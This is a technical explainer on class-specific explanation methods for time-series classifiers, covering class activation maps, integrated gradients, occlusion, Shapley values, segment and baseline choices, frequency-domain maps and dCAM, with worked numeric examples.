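# Explaining time-series classifiers class by class: feature importance, class-specific attention and its limits

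## What does it mean to explain a time-series classifier's decision for one class?

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a heartbeat trace or the output of a motion sensor. A time-series classifier is a program that assigns a whole recording to one of several classes, such as walking or running. It learns from recordings already labeled with their class.

Many of the most accurate classifiers return only a label and a set of probabilities. A doctor who reads "heart attack, 72%" cannot tell which part of the trace mattered, or whether the model relied on a quirk of the recording equipment. Explanation methods try to show this by assigning an importance to each stretch of time and, where there are several sensors, to each sensor. Because a classifier chooses among classes, importance has to be defined for a particular outcome, and "the decision for class c" can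 refer to two different outcomes.

### Series and archives

A univariate series is a single list of numbers, $x_1, \dots, x_T$. A multivariate series has several parallel lists, one for each recorded variable, or channel. BasicMotions, a small benchmark dataset, holds smartwatch recordings of people resting, walking, running and playing badminton. Each recording has six channels, from an accelerometer and a gyroscope, and 100 time points, for 600 numbers in all. A sub-sequence is a contiguous stretch of a series.

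Researchers mostly compare classifiers on two public collections. Eamonn Keogh's group at the University of California, Riverside released the UCR archive in 2002 with 16 univariate datasets, and by 2018 it had grown to 128. The University of East Anglia released the UEA archive in 2018 with 30 multivariate datasets. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the UEA archive to 133 datasets and renamed it Multiverse. Its widest dataset, a set of bird sounds called DuckDuckGeese, has 1,345 channels of 270 time points, or about 363,000 numbers per recording, which is too many to inspect by eye.

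The choice of dataset limits what an explanation can be about. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 UCR datasets to their sources and counted only 38 as real tasks on data sampled over time. In 52 of the 128, the classification target matches no real prediction problem. For the dataset behind the paper's title, the original researchers studied whether airway pressure could reveal bleeding in pigs, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced the trace. Even a good explanation of a classifier trained on that dataset explains what distinguishes one pig from another.

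Alignment can also make a highlighted stretch harder to interpret. Many UCR series come already cut and aligned, so the pattern that distinguishes a class appears at nearly the same position in each series. Swelam and colleagues cite an experiment that shuffled the time points of every series in the same way, and accuracy barely changed on roughly a third of 112 datasets. On such datasets, a highlighted stretch may mark an informative value at a fixed position rather than a shape.

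### The common classifiers

Three convolutional networks appear throughout the literature on explanation. A convolutional layer slides short filters along the series, and each filter responds where the local shape resembles a pattern it has learned. Wang, Yan and Oates (2016) proposed two of the three networks as baselines in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*. Their fully convolutional network (FCN) stacks three layers with filters 8, 5 and 3 points long, averages each final filter's response over the whole series (global average pooling), and passes the averages to a last layer that computes one number per class. Their ResNet is deeper, with three blocks of three convolutional layers and shortcut connections that add each block's input to its output. Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *InceptionTime*, ran filters of length 10, 20 and 40 side by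 side so that one layer can detect both short and long patterns. InceptionTime averages the predictions of five networks, each trained from a different random start, because single networks varied a good deal in accuracy.

Recurrent networks process the series one time point at a time and update a hidden state at each step. The simplest update is $h_t = \sigma(W^{in}x_t + W^{rec}h_{t-1} + b)$, where $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and the matrices $W$ and the vector $b$ are learned. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) add gates that control how much of the previous state is kept at each step.

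Transformers drop the step-by-step reading and let every position draw directly on every other through attention. Each position $j$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$, and the position that gathers information has a query vector $q$. The network computes all of these from the data with learned matrices. It then forms

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

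where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The numbers $a_j$ are the attention weights; they are positive and sum to one. If the scaled products for three positions are 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A survey by Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, counts attention-based models among the inherently interpretable ones, whose explanation comes out of the decision process itself, as opposed to post-hoc methods, which extract an explanation from a finished model.

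One obstacle to reading the weights as an explanation of what mattered is that their formula contains no class. The weights are class-agnostic, meaning they stay the same whether the doctor wants to know about heart attack or about normal rhythm. In *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023) make this point about attention pooling, a simpler design in which learned weights replace the plain average over time.

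Explaining these decisions has become more pressing as transformers have spread. Middlehurst and colleagues found 54 new multivariate classifiers in the peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that used the UEA archive. Of these, 16 were transformers and another 12 were foundation models (pretrained or multi-purpose networks). But an architecture's popularity is a poor guide to its accuracy here. In their own benchmark of 17 classifiers, HIVE-COTE 2.0, a 2021 ensemble with no deep network, had the best average rank, although its lead over several others was not statistically significant.

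### Scores, maps and what makes a map right

Neural classifiers of all these kinds usually end in the same way. The network computes a class score, or logit, $s_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Each probability therefore depends on every score, including those of classes the user may not be thinking about.

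An attribution map, or saliency map, is a set of importance values, one for each time point or for each channel and time point. In signed maps, a positive value marks evidence for a class and a negative value marks evidence against it. A full set of maps for one BasicMotions recording would have 600 values for each of four classes. Methods for computing these maps include taking gradients and replacing stretches of the input to see how the output changes.

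A map of this kind is a local explanation because it concerns a single recording. A global explanation describes how the classifier treats a class across many recordings. *L2GTX* (2026) presents a method that merges local explanations into one summary per class, on the grounds that most explanation work on time series has been local and few global methods exist.

A heat map is usually considered correct if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the map looks to a person, and a map can easily have one without the other. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, a study of image classifiers, Wang and Wang warn that people tend to approve of a heat map when it covers the object in the picture, even though the model may have relied on something in the background. Early and colleagues found a related problem in time series.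 Their networks were biased towards the start and end of each series because the convolutional layers padded the ends with zeros, which created a false signal. A map highlighting the ends would have been faithful to the model, even though it would have looked wrong to anyone who knew the data. Padding with the boundary value instead reduced the bias.

Two kinds of test try to replace the viewer's impression of a map with a measurement. A perturbation test replaces the inputs that the map ranks highest, for instance with zeros or noise, and measures how the model's output changes. A ground-truth test uses synthetic data with the class pattern planted at a known location, and compares the map with that location. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) explain that the perturbation test checks whether the model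 relies on the highlighted region, while the ground-truth test checks whether the discriminating pattern lies there. They expected the two tests to agree, but in their experiments the tests frequently gave contradictory results across classes.

### Two meanings of "class-specific"

Both tests depend on knowing what the map represents, which is often unclear. Papers on time series use "class-specific" in two conflicting senses.

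Early and colleagues call an explanation class-specific when there is a separate map for each class, showing which time points support or refute it. Attention weights fail this requirement because there is one set for all classes. In *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers*, Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues (2022) use a stricter definition, under which a map that highlights stretches shared with other classes is not class-specific, even if the method computed it for that class alone. In their motivating example, a network sorts heartbeats into heart attack, cardiac arrest and normal. A separate map for heart attack covers most of the signal, but much of what it highlights also appears in the maps for the other two classes. Only a burst in the middle of the trace is particular to heart attack. They compare the overlap to fur, which is good evidence of an animal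 but doesn't help tell cats, dogs, foxes and wolves apart.

A *class-conditional* explanation identifies what supports class c, considering only that class's score. A *contrastive* explanation identifies what favours class c over the other classes, leaving out evidence they share. "Class-specific" can serve as the general term for any explanation that depends on the class.

### An example with two patterns

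For example, a classifier might have three classes, with classes 1 and 2 for two heart conditions and class 3 for a normal trace. All three scores are zero when no pattern is present. Pattern P, a distorted stretch common to both conditions, adds 3 to the scores of classes 1 and 2. Pattern Q, a brief burst, adds 1 to the score of class 1 only. A recording that contains both patterns has scores (4, 3, 0).

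| Recording | Scores | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q present | (4, 3, 0) | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Q removed | (3, 3, 0) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| P removed | (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A class-conditional explanation of class 1 accurately gives P an importance of 3 and Q an importance of 1, because P supplies three quarters of the score. Yet removing Q lowers the probability of class 1 more than removing P does, because the classifier cannot distinguish the two conditions without Q but still clearly favors class 1 when only P is removed.

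The reason is that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount $a$ to every score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^a$, which cancels. The ratio of two probabilities is $p_1/p_2 = e^{s_1 - s_2}$. P raises the scores of classes 1 and 2 equally, so class 1 remains $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as probable as class 2. P lowers the probability of class 3 from 0.21 to 0.01, and classes 1 and 2 divide the freed probability in that same ratio, with class 1 getting about 0.15. Q instead changes the gap between class 1 and the next most probable class, which holds most of the remaining probability.

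So the contrastive answer depends on the rival class. For class 1 against class 2, P counts for 0 and Q for 1. For class 1 against class 3, P counts for 3 and Q still for 1. P is therefore the relevant feature for a doctor who wonders why the trace is not normal, and Q for one who is deciding between the two conditions. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, found the same dependence in a network trained on photographs. Several visual features that raised the score for beagle also raised the score for English foxhound, a breed the network often confuses with it, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference between the scores. When the rival was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which is less easily confused with the beagle, more of these features favoured beagle.

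Wang and Wang give an extreme case of this argument using a linear classifier. If the weight of one input feature increases by the same amount for every class, all the scores shift equally and no prediction changes, but the feature's class-conditional importance can grow without limit. They treat this as a reason to reject single-class explanations. That seems too strong as a general rule, because it is still sensible to ask what supports a class's score, and a map for class 1 that left out P would hide most of the evidence for heart disease. The objection does hold against presenting a single-class map as the reason the model chose class 1 over class 2.

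The problem is easy to overlook with two classes because the model can use a single score, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of the positive class. Evidence for one class is then evidence against the other, so the class-conditional and contrastive answers coincide. If the model instead uses two scores and a softmax for the same task, neither score alone is enough to explain the result.

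The example simplifies by assuming that each pattern adds a fixed amount wherever it occurs. In a deep network, the contribution of a recurring pattern may change with the rest of the series. *CoLaX* (2026) is a method that starts from this point and takes the context of the whole sequence into account. The cancellation holds even without the simplification, for any network that ends in a softmax, however the scores are computed.

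The choice between score and probability also affects the result of a perturbation test. Suppose one map ranks P first and another ranks Q first. If the test records the score of class 1, the map with P on top does better, because removing P lowers the score by 3 and removing Q lowers it by only 1. If the test records the probability of class 1, the map with Q on top does better. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated Wang and Wang's experiments and found this split in nine image classifiers. Small changes to the input based on a single-class explanation raised the target class's score, while changes based on an explanation weighted towards the strongest rivals raised its probability and the model's accuracy.

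## How is a class score traced back to stretches of the series?

In the example with patterns P and Q, the setup fixed how much each pattern added to each score, but a trained network just turns hundreds of values into one score $s_c$ per class. An explanation method has to divide that score, or a change in it, among the time points. The main methods all explain the score (or probability) of a class the user picks, but they differ in how they divide it and in what they compare the recording with.

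### Class activation mapping

In networks that end in global average pooling, such as FCN and ResNet, the division takes one line of algebra. The last convolutional layer produces a vector $z_t$ for each time point, with one entry per filter. The network averages these vectors over the $T$ time points, multiplies the average by the class's weight vector $w_c$ and adds a constant $b_c$. Averaging and multiplying are both linear, so their order does not matter:

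$$s_c = w_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_c \cdot z_t + b_c .$$

The class score is the time average of $w_c \cdot z_t$ plus the constant, which isn't assigned to any time point. Each time point therefore contributes $w_c \cdot z_t / T$. The values $w_c \cdot z_t$ form the class activation map (CAM), a technique from image recognition that Wang and colleagues applied to time series. They write the pooling step as a sum, and *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020) also omits the denominator for simplicity. Omitting it multiplies every contribution by $T$ and leaves the ranking of time points unchanged.

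The class affects the shares only through $w_c$, because the vectors $z_t$ are the same for every class. Suppose the recording with P and Q has four time points, with P at points 2 and 3 and Q at point 4. One filter responds to P with (0, 6, 6, 0) and another to Q with (0, 0, 0, 4). Class 1 has weights (1, 1) for the two filters, class 2 has (1, 0) and class 3 has (0, 0). The shares for class 1 are (0, 1.5, 1.5, 1), which add up to its score of 4, and those for class 2 are (0, 1.5, 1.5, 0), which add up to 3. The map is class-conditional, yet P's points rank highest for class 1 even though P does not help separate class 1 from class 2.

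Wang and colleagues looked at maps for CBF, a benchmark with three simple shapes. The network recognised one class mostly by a sharp drop, another by a sharp rise followed by a gentle decline, and the third by a long plateau in the middle.

According to *dCAM* (2022), the method requires a network that has a global average pooling layer before the softmax and is accurate enough. The map has only one value per time point, whatever the number of channels. In FCN, the three layers of filters together make each $z_t$ depend on a window of 14 input points, so a peak in the map locates that window rather than a single measurement.

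### Gradients and integrated gradients

Networks without the pooling layer need another method, such as the gradient $\partial s_c/\partial x_t$, which measures how fast the class score changes when the value at time $t$ changes slightly. It can be computed for any differentiable network. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to turn it into an importance, which are to take its absolute value or to multiply it by the input value $x_t$. The calculation starts from the chosen class's score $s_c$ and runs backwards through the network. CAM is closely related, since in a pooled network the gradient of $s_c$ with respect to $z_t$ is $w_c/T$, and multiplying it by $z_t$ gives that time point's share of the score.

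A gradient describes only small changes, and this can hide important inputs. Take a series of four points with the class score

$$s_c = 4\min(x_1 + x_2,\, 1) + x_3 - x_4 .$$

The first two points form a bump that adds at most 4, a high third point adds to the score, and a high fourth point lowers it. For the recording (1, 1, 2, 0) the score is 4 + 2 − 0 = 6. The bump contributes two thirds of the score, but $x_1 + x_2$ is already well above the limit of 1, so a small change in either point has no effect and the gradient is (0, 0, 1, −1). This effect, called saturation, also occurs in the gates and activation functions of real networks.

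Integrated gradients deals with saturation by following the score along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline series $x'$, often all zeros, to the recording $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t(x) = (x_t - x'_t)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_t}\, d\alpha .$$

With a zero baseline in the example, $x_1 + x_2$ equals $2\alpha$ and reaches the limit halfway along the path. The gradient for point 1 is 4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, which averages to 2. Points 1 and 2 therefore receive 2 each, point 3 receives 2 and point 4 receives 0. The total is 6, which equals the difference between the recording's score and the baseline's. The total matches this difference for every differentiable network, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps.

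The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the output to be explained as the logit of the target class, but many time-series studies explain that class's probability, which also depends on the scores of the other classes.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion replaces part of the series and records how far the class score falls. It needs no access to the inside of the classifier, so it works on any classifier, including those with no gradients, but it can fail on the same example. If it replaces only point 1 with zero, point 2 still holds the bump at its limit and the score stays at 6. The same happens if it replaces only point 2. Occlusion finds the bump only when it replaces both points together, which lowers the score by 4.

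Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, handle such redundancy by testing each input in many contexts. The method treats the inputs as players who join a team one at a time. Let $v(S)$ be the class score when the series keeps its real values only at the players in $S$ and has replacement values everywhere else. With $n$ players in all, player $i$ receives its average contribution over every possible order of joining:

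$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Adding point 1 before point 2 raises the score by 4, and adding it after point 2 leaves the score unchanged, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Shapley values also add up to the difference between the recording's score and the replacement series' score.

| Method and replacement | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Total |
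|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Occlusion, zeros | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley values, zeros | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Any of the last three, with ones instead of zeros | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The Shapley formula runs over every subset of players, and $n$ players have $2^n$ subsets. If each point in a 150-point series is a player, there are about $10^{45}$ subsets. SHAP, the most widely used family of programs for estimating Shapley values, samples the subsets instead, but its estimates get noisier as the number of players grows. Grouping the points into ten segments reduces the number of subsets to 1,024.

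### Why segments, and where to cut them

Working with sub-sequences reduces computation, but there are other reasons to do it. A finely sampled series contains a lot of redundancy like that of points 1 and 2, so replacing one value at the peak of a heartbeat leaves the peak in place. It also adds a jump that was absent from the training data. Replacing the whole peak does remove the evidence, and a person can recognise a peak more easily than scattered points.

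Using segments also assumes that neighbouring points have a similar effect on the prediction, which Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) call temporal coherence in *timeXplain*. Their framework applies SHAP to equal slices of a series, with a separate function for the probability of each class. If the slices are too long, several meaningful peaks can fall into one slice and share a single value. If they are too short, there are too many slices for the available number of samples. After preliminary tests, they chose about one slice for every five points, up to a maximum of 30 slices, and 1,000 random perturbations per recording.

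*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) tests whether cutting a series at natural boundaries is better than cutting it at equal intervals. It compares eight segmentation algorithms. One cuts the series into equal lengths, and the other seven search for points where the signal changes. For example, ClaSP trains a small classifier to tell apart the stretches on either side of a possible cut, and greedy Gaussian segmentation looks for cuts that let each segment fit its own normal distribution.

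The study used five datasets, ranging from GunPoint (hand movements, 150 points per series) to KeplerLightCurves (star brightness, 4,767 points), and four classifiers: ResNet, a random forest, and two fast feature-based methods, MiniRocket and QUANT. It paired each segmentation with two replacement series, giving 16 settings for each of the 20 combinations of dataset and classifier. Papadeas and colleagues scored the explanations with two perturbation tests. InterpretTime has four variants, which overwrite the highest-ranked points with noise or averages. AUC Difference overwrites those points with values from the average series of an opposing class, 4% of the series at a time.

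The scores hardly varied with the segmentation method for most of the 20 combinations. Equal-length segments did at least as well as the algorithms that need more computation, partly because those algorithms often produced nearly equal segments. The clearest exception was ResNet on KeplerLightCurves, where three of the algorithms cut the series very unevenly. Those three scored below the rest when the test injected Gaussian noise and the explanation used a zero replacement, but above the rest when the test inserted the overall mean, so the best segmentation depended on the test. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than how they are chosen. The evidence for this is indirect, because the number of segments is not one of the three factors they analyse (the segmentation method, the replacement series and the test's perturbation).

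Papadeas and colleagues also correct for segment length. A Shapley value belongs to a whole segment $S$, while perturbation tests rank single points. If every point receives the segment's full value $\phi_S$, the points add up to $|S|\,\phi_S$, and long segments get too much weight. The correction gives each point $\phi_S/|S|$ instead. For example, if a segment of 100 points has a value of 3 and a segment of 10 points has a value of 2, the correction lowers the value per point from 3 to 0.03 in the long segment and from 2 to 0.2 in the short one, so the short segment's points now rank first. The correction improved the scores in most cases, most of all on the star data and a dataset of eye movements, where segment lengths varied most. It made practically no difference when segments were equal in length.

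*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) extends the idea to multivariate series. It groups channels that depend on one another, then searches for change points within each group.

### Shapelets and temporal paths

Change-point algorithms split a series where the signal changes, which may not be where the classes differ. Shapelets tie the boundaries to the classes. A shapelet is a short pattern that distinguishes a class from others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on TimeSeries Data* (2021) defines it as a sub-sequence maximally representative of a class. Early methods cut shapelets directly out of the training series. Newer methods learn them by optimisation, and the learned patterns typically apply to the whole dataset rather than to one class.

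*ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses learned shapelets to choose which stretches of a series receive Shapley values. It first trains a small set of shapelets on labelled series, then slides each one along the recording to be explained and marks the stretch where the match exceeds a threshold. To remove a stretch, it replaces it with a straight line between the values at its two ends, which avoids a sudden jump. It then computes Shapley values for the stretches, using only combinations of connected segments to save time. The chosen class affects only this last step, through the classifier's output.

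ShapeX was tested on heartbeat recordings annotated to show the part of the beat that matters for diagnosis. It scored 0.72 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.66 for the next best method and 0.42 for integrated gradients. Filling the gaps with zeros rather than straight lines lowered ShapeX's score by only about 0.01. Leaving out the training term that makes shapelets resemble real stretches of the series lowered it to 0.24.

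On two other datasets, Huang and colleagues found that equal-length segments did clearly worse than shapelet-based ones. The apparent conflict with Papadeas and colleagues may arise because none of the eight algorithms in that study learned its boundaries from the class labels. But because shapelets are learned from the labels, they show where the classes differ in the data, and they can do well on a ground-truth test even if the classifier uses a different stretch. If a classifier relied on something else, such as the false signal from zero-padding that Early and colleagues found at the ends of series, there might be no shapelet there to reveal it.

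Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, bring segments into integrated gradients instead. They object that a path from a zero baseline scales every value by the same factor. The series keeps its shape all the way, so the calculation never shows what happens when one stretch loses its relation to the rest. The shrunken series may also resemble nothing in the training data. TIMING therefore scales only some randomly chosen segments and keeps the rest of the recording at its real values. If the mask $M$ is 1 in the chosen segments and 0 elsewhere, the importance of time point $t$ is

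$$\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\, x_t \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_{\hat y}\big(\alpha M \odot x + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_t}\, d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_t = 1 \right],$$

where $p_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the predicted class, $\odot$ multiplies point by point, and $\mathbb{E}_M$ averages over random masks that include $t$. The default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 points. To save time, the program draws a fresh mask at each step of a single path.

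However, the method does not guarantee completeness. In the four-point example, it gives point 1 a value of 0 when the mask leaves out point 2, because point 2 then keeps the bump at its limit, and a value of 2 when the mask covers both. If a mask that covers one of these points also covers the other with probability $q$, the four values add up to $2 + 4q$ instead of the 6 that completeness requires.

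To compare methods, Jang and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked points one after another and added up the changes in the predicted probabilities, a measure called cumulative prediction difference. On hospital records used to predict deaths, TIMING scored 0.366 over 50 points, while ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.342. Masking random single points instead of segments gave at most 0.354. Across six datasets, TIMING's gain over the next best method ranged from 1% to 110%.

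They designed this measure themselves, arguing that replacing all the top points at once lets evidence for and against the prediction cancel out. The methods' ranking depends a good deal on the measure. When they replaced each method's top 20% of points together, 92% of the hospital predictions stayed the same for ContraLSP, a method that learns a mask, and 97.5% for TIMING, so ContraLSP had found the more influential set. On a synthetic dataset, ContraLSP also recovered far more of the planted features, with recall of 0.85 against TIMING's 0.43, while TIMING led on the cumulative measure.

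### The replacement value

Apart from CAM and the plain gradient, these methods compare the recording with something else, and the last row of the table shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the average training series is 1 at every point. With that series as the baseline, the bump has no importance, because the recording has average values there. Point 4 has an importance of 1, because its unusually low value raises the score. With a zero baseline, point 4 could not have received any importance, because its own value is zero. Neither result is wrong, because each explains the recording's difference from its own baseline, either a typical recording or a flat line at zero.

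The absence of a feature can matter in real data. The GunPoint dataset records actors either drawing a gun or pointing a finger. Mujkanovic and colleagues explained how two classifiers handled one "gun draw" recording. The shapelet-based classifier relied mostly on the absence of a dip where the actor lowered their arm, while WEASEL, which counts short patterns, relied mainly on the draw itself. A map with an unsuitable baseline could entirely miss evidence like the absent dip.

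timeXplain offers six replacement series. They are zeros, the average at each time point, the overall average, random noise around either of these averages, and a real series drawn from the data. The first five are meant to take information away, though none does so completely. The sixth puts contrary information in. Its answer depends on which series the program happens to draw, so Mujkanovic and colleagues average over several draws from each class in turn, and then over the classes. This makes the map more stable, but it also blends separate comparisons, one with each class, into a single answer.

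In *Exploring Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Forest Classification*, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) trained recurrent networks to recognise forest types from a year of satellite readings in ten spectral bands. The hardest task was telling pure stands of Norway spruce from mixed ones, and their best network mistook about a fifth of each class for the other. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gave similar maps for both classes, with high values in a red-edge band (on the border between red and infrared light) around day 150 of the year. In a separate comparison of the two classes, they used the median series of the other class as the baseline, matched to the dates of each recording. The red-edge band remained important, and a short-wave infrared band also stood out, peaking between days 140 and 180.

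This is a more useful answer for someone trying to separate the two forest types, but it still explains only one class's score. It divides up the difference between that class's score for the recording and its score for a typical member of the rival class. The map is not fully contrastive because it doesn't directly use the rival class's score for the recording.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes the question clear, but warns against using a mean state that never occurs in reality. The median of thousands of forest series could well be just as unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey point to a related problem with Shapley values. A program can fill in missing inputs either by ignoring the remaining ones or by choosing values that are likely given them. The two methods generally produce the same Shapley values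 only when the inputs are independent, and neighbouring points in a time series rarely are.

No replacement has been best in every experiment. In the study by Papadeas and colleagues, zeros and the average series usually performed similarly. For MiniRocket on GunPoint, the average series scored better on AUC Difference under every segmentation, while zeros scored better on InterpretTime. The choice of replacement can matter more when single values are occluded. On the hospital records, Jang and colleagues measured a cumulative prediction difference of 0.016 for standard occlusion, which fills in zeros or noise, and 0.120 for a version that fills in values from random training recordings.

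### Patterns that no time point carries

Some classes differ in a way that has no location in time. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) shows this with a network built by hand. Its inputs are pure waves, of about 1 Hz in one class and about 4 Hz in the other. It has one filter that passes slow waves and one that passes fast waves, followed by global average pooling. Integrated gradients over time points highlights parts of the wave at regular intervals, from which it is hard to tell what the network does. CAM would divide the score exactly, but it would be no more helpful because it would mark the crests of the filtered wave from beginning to end.

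Kechris and colleagues solve this by assigning importance to other features of the series, such as its frequency components. If $z = T(x)$ is an invertible transform of the series, the classifier is also a function of $z$, so integrated gradients can follow a path in $z$ instead. The values still add up to the same difference in score. For the slow wave, all the importance now falls on the 1 Hz component.

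timeXplain does the same for classifiers that provide no gradients. Its frequency mapping divides the spectrum into bands, narrow at low frequencies and wider at high ones. The program then filters out a band, or swaps in the same band from another series, and SHAP measures the effect on the probability of the chosen class. Another mapping replaces only the mean or the standard deviation of the whole series, in case the classifier depends on those.

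The wrong mapping can produce a map that looks convincing. If a classifier uses frequencies, removing a spike changes those frequencies, so a time map will show the spike as important. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the explanations of eight classifiers on up to 33 datasets each. The time maps of RISE and a time series forest were among the most alike, with a median correlation of 0.56, even though RISE uses only frequency features and the forest uses intervals of time. The user therefore needs to know roughly how a classifier works before choosing a mapping.

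Kechris and colleagues also tested the approach on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the 3% of frequency components that their map ranked highest changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by 10. The comparison somewhat favours frequencies, since removing one component alters the series at every time point. The frequency map also revealed recordings in which the network had based its estimate on interference, such as the wearer's movements, rather than on the pulse.

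A frequency map, conversely, cannot show when a brief event happened. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) recommends making both a time map and a frequency map. It relies on the uncertainty principle, which limits how concentrated a signal can be in time and frequency at once. If the two maps for a recording are together more concentrated than the principle allows, they cannot show the same feature. The paper reports such violations across several networks and explanation methods. In *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) learn a mask that keeps only a few units, each with a position in both time and frequency.

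## Which channels drive a class, and when?

A class activation map of a six-channel BasicMotions recording has 100 values, one for each time step. It can show that a class score came mostly from the middle of the recording, but not whether it came from the accelerometer or the gyroscope. This is because each filter in the first convolutional layer adds up weighted values from all the channels. If a filter adds two channels, an output of 5 may come from 5 and 0, from 0 and 5, or from 2 and 3. CAM works on the vectors $z_t$ of the last convolutional layer, which are computed from these sums, so no choice of class weights can recover the channels' separate contributions.

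Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give each channel its own values because they work on the inputs directly. CAM can do the same only if the network changes. One option is to slide the filters along each channel separately, so every channel keeps its own features and gets its own map. But then no filter covers two channels together. With global average pooling at the end, the class score is a sum of one term per channel. Such a sum cannot express a rule like "both sensors spike at the same moment".

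### dCAM: changing the order of the channels

*dCAM* (dimension-wise class activation map) keeps the channels together and varies their order. For three channels A, B and C, the network receives three rows, ordered ABC, BCA and CAB. Each channel appears once in every row and once in every position. A filter spans a whole row, so it can compare channels, and CAM produces one map per row. A high value in the first row's map means that the order ABC produced evidence for the class at that time, but it doesn't show which channel was responsible.

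To find the channel, the program passes the recording through the trained network again in $k$ random channel orders, usually 100. Trying every order is rarely possible, since ten channels already have 3.6 million. For each channel $d$, position $p$ and time $t$, the program averages the map values of the rows in which $d$ stood at $p$. If $\bar M_{d,p,t}$ is this average, the importance of channel $d$ at time $t$ is

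$$\mathrm{dCAM}_{d,t} = \mathrm{Var}_p\big(\bar M_{d,p,t}\big)\cdot \mu_t ,$$

where $\mu_t$ is, up to a constant factor, the mean of $\bar M$ over all channels and positions. The mean does the job of an ordinary CAM and picks out the relevant times, while the variance picks out the channels.

For example, suppose that at one time point a row's map value is 5 when A comes first and 2 otherwise. Over all six orders, the averages for A in the three positions are (5, 2, 2), and those for B and for C are (2, 3.5, 3.5). All three channels have a mean of 3. The means are always equal because each channel passes through every row of an arrangement exactly once, so only the spread distinguishes the channels. The variances are 2 for A and 0.5 for B and C, which gives importances of 6, 1.5 and 1.5. B and C have nonzero importance despite having no effect, because A cannot be first when one of them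 is.

The variance is a heuristic. If a network responded to A equally well in every position, the variance would be zero and dCAM would miss the channel. Like CAM, dCAM gives a class-conditional explanation.

*dCAM* tests the method on synthetic data with two kinds of task. In the first, one class has a foreign pattern in two of the channels and the other has none. In the second, both classes contain such patterns, but they differ in whether two of the patterns occur at the same time. The table gives results for ResNet on data built from star brightness curves. Each cell shows the network's accuracy, then the map's area under the precision-recall curve against the known location of the patterns. Random maps score 0.02 or less.

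| Task | Channels | Ordinary ResNet, CAM | Separate channels, CAM | Reordered channels, dCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern present | 10 | 0.95, 0.07 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.38 |
| Pattern present | 100 | 0.64, 0.003 | 1.00, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.26 |
| Patterns coincide | 10 | 0.71, 0.03 | 0.53, 0.03 | 1.00, 0.43 |
| Patterns coincide | 20 | 0.61, 0.02 | 0.55, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.43 |
| Patterns coincide | 40 | 0.58, 0.01 | 0.51, 0.01 | 0.58, 0.05 |

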